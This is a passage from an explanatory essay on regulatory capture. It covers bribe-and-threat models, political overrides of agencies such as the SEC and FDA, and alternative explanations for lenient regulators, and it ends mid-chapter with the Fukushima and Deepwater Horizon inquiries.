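In the model, an official who does a group a favor bears a cost c, which includes guilt and the risk of getting caught. The group offers a bribe b and threatens a punishment that would do the official p worth of harm. The official accepts if

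b + p ≥ c

Suppose c is $100,000. A group that can't threaten the official has to pay the full $100,000. If the group threatens a lawsuit that the official would pay $80,000 to avoid, a bribe of $20,000 is enough.

Threats are also cheap because the group has to carry them out only against officials who refuse. Suppose four officials in five can accept a bribe, while the fifth is incorruptible or too closely watched. Bribes and punishments both become harder to deliver as they grow. Delivering $20,000 of either costs the group $8,000, while $80,000 costs $128,000 and $100,000 costs $200,000. With bribes alone, the group must offer $100,000, which costs it $200,000 each time it succeeds. The cheapest mix is a $20,000 bribe and an $80,000 threat, which costs $40,000 per success, including the cost of punishing those who refuse. When groups can use threats, those with much less at stake can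 afford to try, and the bribes they pay are smaller. Dal Bó and colleagues think this may partly explain why American interest groups spend so little on politics compared with what they can gain from it.

The model assumes officials believe the threat. Carrying out a threat against an official who has already refused costs the group money and gains it nothing from that official. But a group that will deal with many officials has a reason to follow through, just as a firm has a reason to keep its promises about jobs. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded the resignation of 463 mayors. Two months later, 222 had resigned and two were dead.

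Threats can sway even honest officials. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models groups that can only threaten officials. The officials would choose good policies if nobody harassed them, but under harassment they do so only some of the time. A regulator who would never take money may still drop a case to spare the agency a ruinous lawsuit.

Threats also discourage able people from taking office. Suppose the job in the example pays $150,000. An official who refuses suffers $80,000 of harm. One who accepts gets $20,000 for something that costs them $100,000, and so also loses $80,000. Either way the job is worth only $70,000, and people who can earn more elsewhere won't apply. A bribe without a threat only covers the cost of the favor, so the job would still be worth $150,000. The government would have to pay $230,000 to attract the same people despite the threats.

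But higher pay may provoke more threats. In *Plata y Plomo*, Pulejo and Querubín (2023) found that better-paid politicians did more to prevent corruption in public procurement but also faced more criminal violence. The model can account for this if well-paid officials have more to lose from a scandal. If c rises to $150,000, the cheapest threat in the example rises from $80,000 to $120,000. But Pulejo and Querubín attribute the lower corruption to changes in incumbents' behavior and found no sign that better candidates ran, so their study doesn't confirm the prediction about able people.

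Legal immunity protects officials from malicious lawsuits, but it also shields corrupt officials. Dal Bó and colleagues find that immunity reduces corruption where courts are weak, because those courts catch few bribe-takers and dismiss few false accusations. Where courts work well, immunity increases corruption. In 2002 Mario Blejer, the president of Argentina's central bank, asked for immunity because banks found it easy to sue their regulators. Congress refused, and he resigned.

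In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm's threats also raise the reward the legislature must pay to keep the agency honest. In the electricity example, $13.6 million was enough to outbid the firm. If the firm could also threaten the agency with $3 million of harm, the legislature would have to offer $16.6 million.

### Going over the agency's head

A group with friends in the legislature or the cabinet may never need to approach the agency. It can seek a political override, in which an elected or appointed superior overrules, silences or replaces a technical agency. The agency may already have reported the truth, so rewarding it for honesty would not help.

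In 2000 the large accounting firms were selling consulting to companies whose accounts they audited. Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the SEC, thought this made auditors too eager to please their clients, and the SEC proposed to restrict it. In a letter to Congress that the SEC (2000) released in October, he pointed out that existing rules already prohibited most of the ten services the proposal listed. Under the proposal, the firms could still sell consulting to companies they did not audit.

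Levitt later told reporters that the industry had hired "six or seven lobbying firms", according to Salon's *Let the games begin!* (2002). He described "constant threats that our budget would be cut", and recalled senators warning that the SEC would get no funding if it went ahead. In another SEC (2000) letter, he told a congressman that Representative Henry Bonilla planned to delay the rule by adding a rider, or extra provision, to a spending bill for labor, health and education programs.

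Companies also objected to the rule. Lay (2000), chief executive of the energy company Enron, wrote to Levitt that it could stop Enron from using its auditor to check the company's internal controls. A partner at that auditor, Arthur Andersen, had secretly helped write the letter.

The SEC adopted a weaker rule in November. It listed nine services as incompatible with an auditor's independence, some of which were already restricted, and required more disclosure (Baker, 2000, *SEC Adopts Auditor Independence Rule Amendments*). But auditors kept much of their consulting work. Frontline attributes the retreat to intense pressure from Congress, including the threats to the SEC's funding. After Enron collapsed, Levitt urged the Senate to reconsider banning auditors from performing a client's internal audit or designing its information systems (Levitt, 2002, *Opening Statement by Arthur Levitt*).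 Congress enacted both bans later that year.

Members of Congress had also made reasonable objections. In a July 2000 letter, they complained that the proposal seemed hurried and left too little room for public participation (Congress, 2000). At a Senate hearing, according to Financial Planning's *Auditor Independence Rules Contested*, one senator asked why disclosure would not be enough. An article from the Cato Institute argues that the SEC had made threats of its own by hinting that it would widen an investigation of the firms. Levitt himself said that the original rule probably would not have prevented the fraud at Enron. But the threat to defund the whole SEC did not address the merits of the auditor rule. Robert Torricelli, a senator who had opposed the rule, told Levitt in 2002, "We were wrong. You were right."

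Congress had used spending bills this way before. Lightwave's *Appropriations bill quashes FCC audit of incumbents' central-office records* (1999) reports that the House voted 217 to 210 for a spending bill that would have stopped the Federal Communications Commission from enforcing accounting rules for telephone companies. The commission had found that local telephone companies could not account for $5 billion of assets.

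In other cases a superior gives the order. In 2011 the maker of Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, asked the FDA to let people of any age buy it without a prescription. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed that it was safe and effective for everyone who could become pregnant. That December the secretary of health and human services, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered the FDA to refuse. She said the company had not studied the youngest girls, and that about a tenth of girls can become pregnant by age 11. Hamburg published her own conclusion the same day.

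In April 2013, in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, the federal judge Edward Korman ruled that the order was politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. Very few 11-year-olds would use the drug, and the FDA did not normally demand such data. He ordered the government to remove the age limits. The government appealed, but in June it dropped the appeal and approved Plan B One-Step for sale to all ages.

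No regulated company gained from Sebelius's order, and the drug's maker lost sales. The likeliest beneficiary was the administration, which faced an election in 2012 and had reason to avoid an argument about teenagers and contraception. Opponents of easier access also got what they wanted, but under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this counts as capture only if they brought the order about, and the outcome alone does not prove that they did.

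### A subcommittee and its agency

Both disputes became public because the agency had taken a position its superiors disliked. Another agency may keep quiet to avoid a dispute it expects to lose. Weingast and Moran therefore argue in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that rare investigations do not prove Congress leaves agencies alone. They compare hearings and sanctions to a "club behind the door", which Congress seldom needs to use on an agency that knows it is there.

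Weingast and Moran tested this on the Federal Trade Commission, which by 1979 had a reputation for being out of control. It was pursuing oil companies, cereal makers, undertakers and advertisers who targeted children. Congress then held hostile hearings and halted the commission's most controversial work. Weingast and Moran measured support for consumer activism among members of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the commission, using ratings from a liberal group, Americans for Democratic Action. These ratings correctly predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on commission issues.

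Between 1964 and 1976, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer law on lending in years when the subcommittee's ratings were higher, and a smaller share under older laws, such as those on fur and wool labels. After the 1976 election, a new subcommittee had six members, only two of them from the previous fourteen. The subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. On this account, the commission got into trouble because it was still doing what the previous subcommittee had wanted.

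The evidence is suggestive, but a change in public opinion could have moved both the senators and the commission. According to the notes in adambrown.info's *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe objected that such studies neglect other institutions and show only that Congress could control an agency. If Weingast and Moran are right, an industry with four allies on a six-member subcommittee has little need to court the agency. They warn that tying agencies more closely to such committees could make matters worse.

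### Accountability or capture?

Politicians who overrule an agency can reply that voters elected them and not the regulators. Elena Kagan, writing as a law professor before she joined the Supreme Court, argued that presidential control makes agencies more transparent and more responsive to the public. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about the president's power to dismiss regulators, the Supreme Court majority went further. It argued that officials must answer to the president so that the president can answer to the people, and that independence from the president often just makes an agency more subservient to Congress. Kagan joined the dissent. Rebecca Slaughter, the dismissed commissioner who brought the case, argued in an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) that independence lets commissions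 base their decisions on the facts.

Elected officials can legitimately control regulators, but an interest group can get them to use that control on its behalf. Overriding a regulator looks more like accountability if the official acts openly and gives reasons that others can check, and more like capture if the pressure is private, the reasons have little to do with the decision, and a group that lobbied for the override benefits.

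| | Auditor rule, 2000 | Emergency contraception, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Public letters and hearings, but also private threats | A public order |
| Stated reasons | Some concerned the rule, but the budget threats did not | Concerned the drug, but a court rejected them |
| Who gained | Accounting firms that had lobbied against the rule | No regulated company; probably the administration |

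The auditor case looks more like capture, while the contraception case looks more like a bad political decision, which a court could correct because Sebelius had to give reasons. Asking who gained is the least reliable of these tests on its own, since a sound decision can also enrich someone.

### Protecting officials from their superiors

The usual protection is a fixed term during which the president can dismiss an official only for cause. Federal Trade Commissioners serve seven years, and the law allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". This lowers p in the acceptance condition, because a commissioner has less to fear from reporting an unwelcome fact. The drawback is that voters who want a different policy may have to wait years for it.

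Most of this protection is now gone in the United States. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so, 6–3, and overruled the 1935 decision that had allowed such protections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), members of dozens of similar commissions probably now serve at the president's pleasure. Statutes still set their terms, but those terms offer little security if the president can cut them short.

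The Court exempted the Federal Reserve's governors because of what it called the bank's distinct historical tradition. It did not settle whether Congress can still protect officials whom agency heads appoint. A law professor told the ABA Journal that the ruling might also give the president more power to remove ordinary federal workers, although other precedents protect them.

Congress can still make an agency harder to control by other means. It can require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or require a supermajority vote so that at least one member of the minority party has to agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may leave an agency slow or unable to act. That would suit an industry that prefers no regulation.

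An agency with its own income is harder to threaten through its budget. Levitt told ProPublica in 2010 that five SEC chairs had tried to persuade Congress to let the SEC fund itself. He thought legislators refused because controlling its budget helped them raise campaign money from both sides of every dispute. Independent funding has been on firmer legal ground since 2024, when the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual spending bills. But Congress can still change how an agency is funded, and in 2025 it cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half. Independent funding also weakens a legitimate check on waste, and an agency funded by industry fees may become dependent on the industry.

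If an agency had a right to publish its findings before its superior decides, elected politicians would keep the final decision, but the superior would have to explain any disagreement, as Sebelius did. American officials have no general right to do this, and the Supreme Court held in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Congress could require publication by statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies' work, so such a requirement would probably be legally safer than a limit on dismissals. It would need exceptions for trade secrets and security, which a superior could abuse. Officials whom the president can dismiss may also soften a report before they publish it.

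## When is a lenient agency not a captured one?

Officials can be lenient even when no firm or superior is pressing them. Stigler made little allowance for this. In 1975 he wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". By that reasoning, if a policy benefits large firms, we should infer that someone designed it to. But nearly every policy benefits somebody, so, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, anyone who looks for a winner is almost certain to find one.

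*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) shows that an agency may favor large firms even if it cares nothing about them. Other theories attribute leniency to officials' fear of complaints or blame, or to a lack of staff.

### Agencies that guard their reputations

Carpenter starts with an agency's reputation, meaning what others believe about its competence and aims. A good reputation wins the agency public support and more freedom from politicians, protects it from attack and helps it recruit. The agency therefore has several audiences, which may want different things. Patients may want the FDA to approve a drug quickly, while scientists and legislators will hold the agency responsible if the drug proves dangerous.

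In Carpenter's model, an agency watches the results of drug trials and decides when it has seen enough to approve. It treats approval as irreversible because withdrawing a bad drug later does not restore its reputation once everyone has seen the mistake. The agency may wait even when a drug looks good on average, since another trial could reveal a serious danger. How long it waits depends on how much it still has to learn.

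Suppose two firms each submit a drug that would prevent 80 deaths a year for the next ten years. The agency expects each drug's side effects to cause 60 deaths a year. It knows the first firm well and is sure its drug will cause either 50 or 70 deaths a year. The second firm is new, and its drug will cause either none or 120. In each case the two figures are equally likely, and a one-year trial would show which is right. The table gives the average number of lives each choice saves, minus the deaths the drug causes.

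| | Approve now | Wait for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar firm's drug | 200 | 180 |
| New firm's drug | 200 | 360 |

The agency has no preference between the two firms, but it approves the familiar firm's drug at once and makes the new firm wait. The familiar firm's drug prevents more deaths than it causes whatever the trial result, so a trial can't change the decision. Testing the new firm's drug can stop the agency from approving one that kills 120 people a year.

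Familiarity can even outweigh a poor safety record. If the familiar firm's drug would cause either 65 or 75 deaths a year, the agency expects it to be more dangerous than the new firm's but still approves it immediately, because waiting would reduce the lives saved from 100 to 90. Delay also hurts small firms more, since a start-up with one product may run out of money.

Carpenter's other mechanism favors whoever reaches a market first. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease, and any drug for it helps 40 percent of those who take it. The first drug helps 40,000 people. The second can help only 24,000 of the remaining 60,000, so fewer people press for it and the agency takes longer to approve it. Large firms gain from this if they tend to enter new markets earlier.

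The model assumes that patients stop lobbying the agency once they have a drug that works, even if they would like a cheaper one. AIDS activists behaved much like this. They crowded the FDA's headquarters while the agency was reviewing an early treatment, but protested about high prices at the New York Stock Exchange.

Carpenter's evidence comes from earlier studies of the FDA. One found that among drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, those from firms with more employees, research and past applications were reviewed faster. A 1995 study by Congress's audit office found that reviews were shorter for firms that had submitted more drugs. Other research, including Carpenter's own, found that drugs reached the market sooner if the firm was experienced, and later if other drugs already treated the disease. The model fits all of these findings, but capture might explain them too.

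### Officials who avoid complaints

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) describes officials who want to do a good job but also want to look competent. The economist George Hilton coined "minimal squawk" in 1972 for regulators who keep firms quiet in the hope of an industry job, but Leaver's regulators care about their reputation with any future employer, or just with their peers.

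In Leaver's model, a regulator must decide whether to be tough or generous with a utility. The regulator should be tough if the utility's costs are low, but only the utility knows its costs for certain. The utility announces that it will publicize any wrongly tough decision and say nothing about a wrongly generous one.

Suppose half of all regulators are able and judge costs correctly 90 percent of the time, while the rest are right only 60 percent of the time. If all of them follow their own judgment, outsiders will draw these conclusions:

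| What outsiders see | Chance that the regulator is able |
|---|---|
| A tough decision, and no complaint | 60% |
| A tough decision that the utility shows was wrong | 20% |
| A generous decision | 50% |

A less able regulator who is tough has a 60 percent chance of the first result and a 40 percent chance of the second, for an average of 44 percent. Being generous is safer, at 50 percent. An able regulator averages 56 percent by being tough, so has no reason to hide. Less able regulators can't always be generous, though, because outsiders would then take any tough decision as proof of ability, and less able regulators would be tempted to make one. They end up being generous too often, without the utility ever having to pay them.

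Leaver tests this using the length of commissioners' terms. Commissioners with short terms will soon need other work, so they should worry more about their reputations. Longer terms should therefore make commissions tougher if Leaver is right, but softer if utilities buy leniency, because utilities and commissioners would have more time to build trust.

The data cover 99 electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. When a utility's costs are falling, the tough decision for regulators is to open a formal review that could cut its prices. Where costs had fallen most, the estimated chance of a review in a given year was about 12 percentage points higher when regulators served six-year terms instead of five-year terms. The chance was no higher with the longer terms where costs had risen most. Each extra year in a term was also associated with household prices about 0.07 cents lower per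 kilowatt-hour, or roughly $7 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

The records often don't show whether the utility or the commission asked for a review. But utilities usually ask for higher prices, so the lower prices suggest that commissions initiated the extra reviews. Experience could also explain the extra reviews, since longer-serving commissioners may know more. But Leaver points to 11 states that shortened their commissioners' terms. The share of utilities facing a review dropped by about 20 percentage points at once, before the commissioners could have lost any experience.

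Leaver's published 2009 version also rejects the capture explanation. The results count against Martimort's prediction that long relationships lead to side contracts, at least for terms of this length. They don't rule out that some leniency was bought, because both motives may have been present.

### Officials who avoid blame

Complaints can come from the public too. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood argues that officials often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because people notice losses more than gains. Officials can protect themselves by presenting events favourably, passing responsibility to others or following procedures that are easy to defend. Leaver quotes an earlier study in which a manager in Britain's National Health Service did not intend to risk "making a mistake that someone can criticize me on".

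Blame avoidance predicts delay, rigid procedure, and sometimes excessive strictness. Suppose a drug would prevent 80 deaths and cause 20. If the agency gets five times as much blame for a death it causes as for one it fails to prevent, it will refuse the drug. Blame is uneven because families know whom to blame when a drug kills someone, but people who die waiting for a drug may never learn that it existed.

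The same official may be strict with drugs and lenient with electricity prices, depending on who would notice a mistake and complain.

### Too few staff, honest mistakes and elections

An agency with too few inspectors will miss violations at firms with no political influence as well as at powerful ones, and it should catch more when it hires more people. An agency that makes honest mistakes should sometimes make ones that hurt the industry, and it should correct its mistakes when it learns better.

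An agency may also be lenient because voters chose a government that wants lighter enforcement. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe research by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer on US mine safety enforcement. It varied with the political appointees in charge and became more aggressive after well-publicized disasters, and the industry's influence did not explain these changes. A critic who looked only at the years of light enforcement might have concluded that mining companies had captured the agency.

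### What would prove capture?

Carpenter and Moss set out three things that anyone who alleges capture should show:

- what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that evidence could prove the account wrong
- that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's
- that the industry meant to bring this about, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change

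Researchers often leave out the last of these and rely on motive instead. The Federal Radio Commission's refusal to add broadcast frequencies in 1927 became a textbook case of capture because existing stations had reason to want fewer competitors. But according to Wallach, David Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the records and found that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs feared losing their frequencies. The broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

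*Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter 2014) points out that an agency may also agree with an industry because the public interest coincides with the industry's.

Minimal squawk is harder to classify. Leaver contrasts it with capture, by which she means bribery. But a utility that deliberately threatens to expose only the mistakes that hurt it is acting with intent, so a repeated pattern of such threats could meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. If commissioners are timid only because court hearings expose tough decisions to more scrutiny, the utility has done nothing, so this isn't capture.

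### Why do large firms get faster approval?

Suppose a drug agency takes 12 months to approve drugs from large, established firms and 18 months for drugs from small ones. Every theory can explain this gap, but they differ in what else they predict.

| Explanation | Why large firms wait less | What to look for next |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Officials want their rewards or fear their threats | A gap that remains between firms with equally long records at the agency, and evidence of what the firms did |
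| Slow learning | The agency knows them better | A much smaller gap between firms with equally long records, and the most protection for early drugs where patients are well organized |
| Minimal squawk | They can publicize a wrongful refusal | More favoritism from officials who will soon need another job |
| Blame avoidance | A familiar name is easier to defend | Long waits for unusual drugs, even from large firms, and slower reviews after a scandal |
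| Staff shortage | Their applications are more complete and take less work | A smaller gap after the agency hires reviewers |
| Honest error | Reviewers overrate their products | A smaller gap once reviewers see how the products perform |

Carpenter suggests comparing firms that have submitted the same number of drugs. If the gap then falls from six months to one, familiarity seems to explain most of it. But a firm that often deals with an agency can also sustain a hidden exchange of favors more easily, so adjusting for past applications could remove some of the evidence of capture along with the effect of familiarity. Familiarity and capture may also operate together, since in Carpenter's model a firm's political influence increases the advantage of entering a market early.

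Comparing how safe approved drugs turn out to be won't show whether an agency is captured either. A neutral agency can let more harmful products through from the firms it knows best. In the earlier example, the familiar firm's approved drug causes an average of 60 deaths a year and the new firm's causes none, because the trial keeps the dangerous version of the new firm's drug off the market.

Evidence about particular officials is more useful. For example, patent examiners favored the firms that later hired them, but they also favored other firms near those, which familiarity does not explain.

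### The wrong remedy

Short terms can guard against capture because they give a firm less time to build a corrupt relationship with an official. But in Leaver's model they also make officials more anxious to avoid complaints, so they can make a fearful agency worse. After a scandal at the Bank of Italy in 2005, the economy minister proposed limiting the governor's term to five years, and Leaver warned that this might make financial regulation more timid.

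Reducing commissioners' discretion has mixed effects. A rule that requires a review whenever a utility's costs fall by 5 percent could help timid commissioners, because the utility can't blame them for following it. But if a rule only adds steps before anyone can act, it gives them more excuses for not acting. Extra approvals also take up time at an agency that is already short of staff.

When an industry is divided among several regulators, a firm that wants to hide something may have to win over all of them. But Moss and Carpenter warn that if the real problem is a lack of expertise, dividing the work could leave each regulator more dependent on the industry.

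To make officials less timid, Leaver suggests longer terms, though not jobs for life, and appointing more older civil servants, who have less need to impress a future employer. She also proposes independent audits that publicize good decisions as well as mistakes. If an agency favors established firms because it knows them better, it could help new firms design their trials so that it learns about those firms sooner. Protecting the agency from politics would not help in this case, because Carpenter's regulator favors established firms without any political pressure from them.

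### Is the standard too strict?

Wallach calls Carpenter and Moss's definition "exceptionally demanding" and says that probably no case meets it without controversy. Some contributors to their own book don't apply it. One contributor infers capture from an industry's sustained influence over transportation rules without saying what the public interest required.

A strict standard will miss real cases because firms and officials hide their side contracts or never need to spell them out. Carpenter and Moss admit that they may underdiagnose capture, but they think overdiagnosis is now far more common. They give examples of overdiagnosis but don't count either kind of error, and capture is least likely to leave a record when it succeeds.

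It makes more sense to let the standard of proof depend on what will be done if an agency is judged captured. Suppose one in five suspicious agencies is captured, and each captured agency costs the public $20 million. A $1 million audit that would find and end any capture is worth $4 million on average, so suspicion is enough to justify it. Abolishing all five agencies would eliminate four honest ones along with the captured one, so abolition requires stronger evidence.

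Such audits would need investigators who can demand documents and question officials, because statistics alone rarely reveal intent. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has proposed giving this job to inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US agencies. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, calls this a good start but worries that inspectors general are already too busy. He also wants an executive order that sets clear criteria for measuring capture, since there is still no agreed list of warning signs.

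## What did the Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon inquiries find?

Investigators rarely get to question an agency's officials at length until something goes badly wrong. President Obama appointed a commission after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and Japan's parliament appointed one after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The Japanese commission concluded that the nuclear industry had captured its regulators, while the American one mostly described an agency too weak for its job.

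### Fukushima's regulators

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. The cooling systems failed and three reactors melted down. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018) describes the parliamentary commission that investigated the accident. Kiyoshi Kurokawa chaired the commission, which was the first of its kind in Japan. Its ten members could request documents and ask parliament to use its own investigative powers. They interviewed more than 1,000 people over about 900 hours, and questioned 38 key figures at hearings that anyone could watch online.

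The Fukushima inquiry's July 2012 report called the accident man-made and blamed TEPCO, the government and two regulators. The regulators were the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which enforced the rules, and the Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the safety guidelines. TEPCO feared that new requirements would disrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, so it lobbied against them through the electricity companies' federation.

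A company that strengthens an old reactor seems to admit that the reactor was not safe enough before, which matters in lawsuits. The officials who approved the reactor have a similar reason to leave it alone, even if they want nothing from the company.

### What the regulators knew

The reactor buildings stood about 10 meters above the sea, and TEPCO had prepared for a tsunami of less than 6 meters. According to the commission, NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a wave that reached the buildings could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but gave the company no specific instructions. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters, but it did not give NISA that figure until March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

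TEPCO kept hard information from its regulator, NISA, but NISA already knew enough in 2006 to act. It didn't know how likely the danger was because it lacked information, but that doesn't explain why it did nothing about a danger it had recognized.

The Nuclear Safety Commission's guidelines did not require plants to prepare for a long blackout. When it reviewed this policy in the early 1990s, the commission asked the electricity companies to write the explanation of why such preparation was unnecessary. It had settled on that conclusion before asking for the argument, so it was not simply depending on industry for information. The accident began with a blackout, and TEPCO's accident manual had no instructions for a long one.

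NISA handled earthquake checks similarly. After the guidelines changed in 2006, it required companies to reassess existing plants. TEPCO sent in interim reports in 2009, then decided internally to move the deadline for its final report from June 2009 to January 2016. NISA went along with the delay and left TEPCO to decide whether to reinforce the plant. TEPCO had not reinforced Units 1 through 3 by the time of the accident. NISA was weak partly because Japan's legislature had not required companies to bring old reactors up to new standards.

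### Jobs and promotions

NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power, and staff moved between the two. An official who was strict with the industry one year might have to promote it the next. The ministry's own career system therefore discouraged strictness, even when no company offered the official anything.

Companies also hired retired officials, a practice the Japanese call *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". According to The Japan Times' *Utilities got 68 ex-bureaucrats via amakudari* (2011), 68 former METI officials had taken top positions at the country's 12 electricity suppliers over 50 years, and 13 still held such positions. TEPCO's hiring of Toru Ishida caused particular anger after the accident. He had headed METI's energy agency until the summer of 2010 and became a senior adviser at TEPCO the following January, according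 to The Japan Times' *METI hit for amakudari habits that put retirees in Tepco* (2011).

These figures show that the rewards existed, but not that they made officials more lenient. TEPCO was the largest of the 12 suppliers, yet it took on only five of the 68 officials, slightly less than an equal share. Ishida had run the agency that promoted energy production, not the one that inspected reactors. To show an effect, investigators would have to compare how officials treated their future employers with how they treated other companies, as researchers did with patent examiners.

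More direct evidence of favoritism comes from before the accident. In 2000 an inspector who had worked at Fukushima Daiichi told the government that TEPCO had hidden cracks in its equipment. Officials passed his information to TEPCO, and the public didn't hear about it until 2002, when the company's president and other top executives resigned.

### Was it Japanese culture?

Kurokawa also blames Japanese habits of deference. In his preface to the report's English summary, he called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He and Ninomiya argue that employees who expect to spend their whole careers in one organization learn to put it first and avoid criticizing it. As an example, they say that Japanese people at social events often give their company's name before their own.

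Gerald Curtis, a political scientist who studies Japan, objected in the *Financial Times* that blaming culture excuses the individuals who made the decisions. A comparison with the Onagawa plant supports him. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake's epicenter but survived because another company had built it almost 15 meters above the sea. Both companies had the same regulators and national culture.

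A ten-year follow-up by a private group, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022), gives a narrower cultural explanation. It describes Japanese regulation as "homework style". Regulators listed the accidents they could anticipate and set requirements for each. Companies worked to meet the requirements, then believed their plants were safe and told the public so. This helped sustain what the Japanese call the safety myth. Strict rules of this kind can still leave a plant defenseless against an accident that isn't on the list, even if honest officials enforce them.

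### How strong is the case for capture?

Fukushima fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture better than most cases because the companies lobbied deliberately and repeatedly, and regulators then dropped or delayed measures that would have made plants safer. The commission is less convincing on why the regulators gave in. The career system probably mattered, but NISA's officials also knew less about reactors than the companies did, and they worked for a government that wanted more nuclear power regardless of TEPCO's lobbying.

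Three other major investigations looked at the same events, and *Lessons From Fukushima* compares all four. TEPCO conducted one of them and maintained that nobody could have foreseen such a tsunami. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations interviewed 772 people for another (*Executive Summary of the Final Report*, 2012). The committee called for future regulators to be more independent, but also to have better experts, which would help even if the old regulators had not been captured.

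It is also uncertain whether a stricter regulator would have prevented the accident. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not owe damages to evacuees. Three of the four justices reasoned that even if the government had ordered a seawall based on TEPCO's 2008 calculation, the tsunami would probably have flooded the plant, because it was larger than calculated and came from more directions. The fourth justice thought the government could also have required watertight buildings. A regulator can be captured even if its leniency makes no difference to the outcome.

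The commission itself had trouble getting information from TEPCO. It suspected that the earthquake had damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, and wanted to look inside the building. It gave up the visit after a TEPCO manager wrongly told its members that the building was completely dark, and could only recommend that someone else investigate. In 2014 Japan's new regulator rejected the commission's theory.

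### An agency with three jobs

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well, which BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, and the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling investigated for six months, without the power to force anyone to testify. In January 2011 it traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It also found complacency in both the industry and the government.

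The government's regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department. Since 1982 it had leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and policed their safety. The commission thought the billions of dollars MMS collected gave the agency a reason to promote drilling at the expense of safety.

Carrigan, who wrote a book about agencies with several missions, disputes that combining these jobs explains the failures in the Gulf or at Fukushima. At MMS, separate divisions collected revenue and policed safety, so inspectors had no direct reason to care how much money came in. An agency that put revenue first should also have been good at collecting it, but Danielle Brian, who led the watchdog group POGO, told Congress that MMS had failed to collect billions of dollars that companies owed (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*). She also supported splitting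 up the agency.

Carrigan's objection is weaker against the combination of leasing and safety, because the same division handled both. Its managers had to issue leases and permits quickly but also slow down any that looked dangerous. The commission showed that these goals conflicted, but not that the conflict changed any decision about the Macondo well.

### Too few inspectors

The evidence that MMS lacked capacity is much stronger. At a 2010 U.S. House hearing, members heard that drilling had grown rapidly over two decades and moved into much deeper water, while MMS stayed small and struggled to recruit engineers and inspectors. An Interior Department review that September found that the agency had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for about every 54, compared with one for every five on the Pacific coast.

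Nearly half of the inspectors who answered the review's survey said they had not received enough training. Some relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting.

MMS also depended on the industry to write its rules. Eilperin and Higham (2010) report in *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure* that two weeks after the blowout, the agency finalized a regulation on controlling pressure in deepwater wells. The text came from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group, as it had for dozens of earlier rules. The commission objected that the institute was also the industry's main lobbyist, which made it an unreliable source of safety standards.

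MMS had no rule for many decisions. *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011) reprints a passage in which the commissioners note that MMS did not require a negative-pressure test, where a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The Deepwater Horizon's crew ran one anyway and misread the result, which was a major cause of the blowout. A rule requiring the test might have helped only if it also explained how to run and interpret it.

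The National Academies found that industry and government had both trusted blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency, despite many warnings that they could fail. Companies had a great deal to lose if a preventer failed, so they probably weren't hiding what they knew. The government's trust looks more like a mistake it shared with industry than a favor to it.

The commission compared American waters with European ones to argue that better regulation was possible. From 2004 to 2009, according to figures quoted by Weaver, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in US waters. The commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely reason. European regulators such as Norway's require companies to show how they will control their own risks. MMS had considered a similar approach since 1991 but left it voluntary. The comparison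 is only suggestive, because platforms, weather and working practices also differ between the Gulf and the North Sea.

### Who kept the agency weak?

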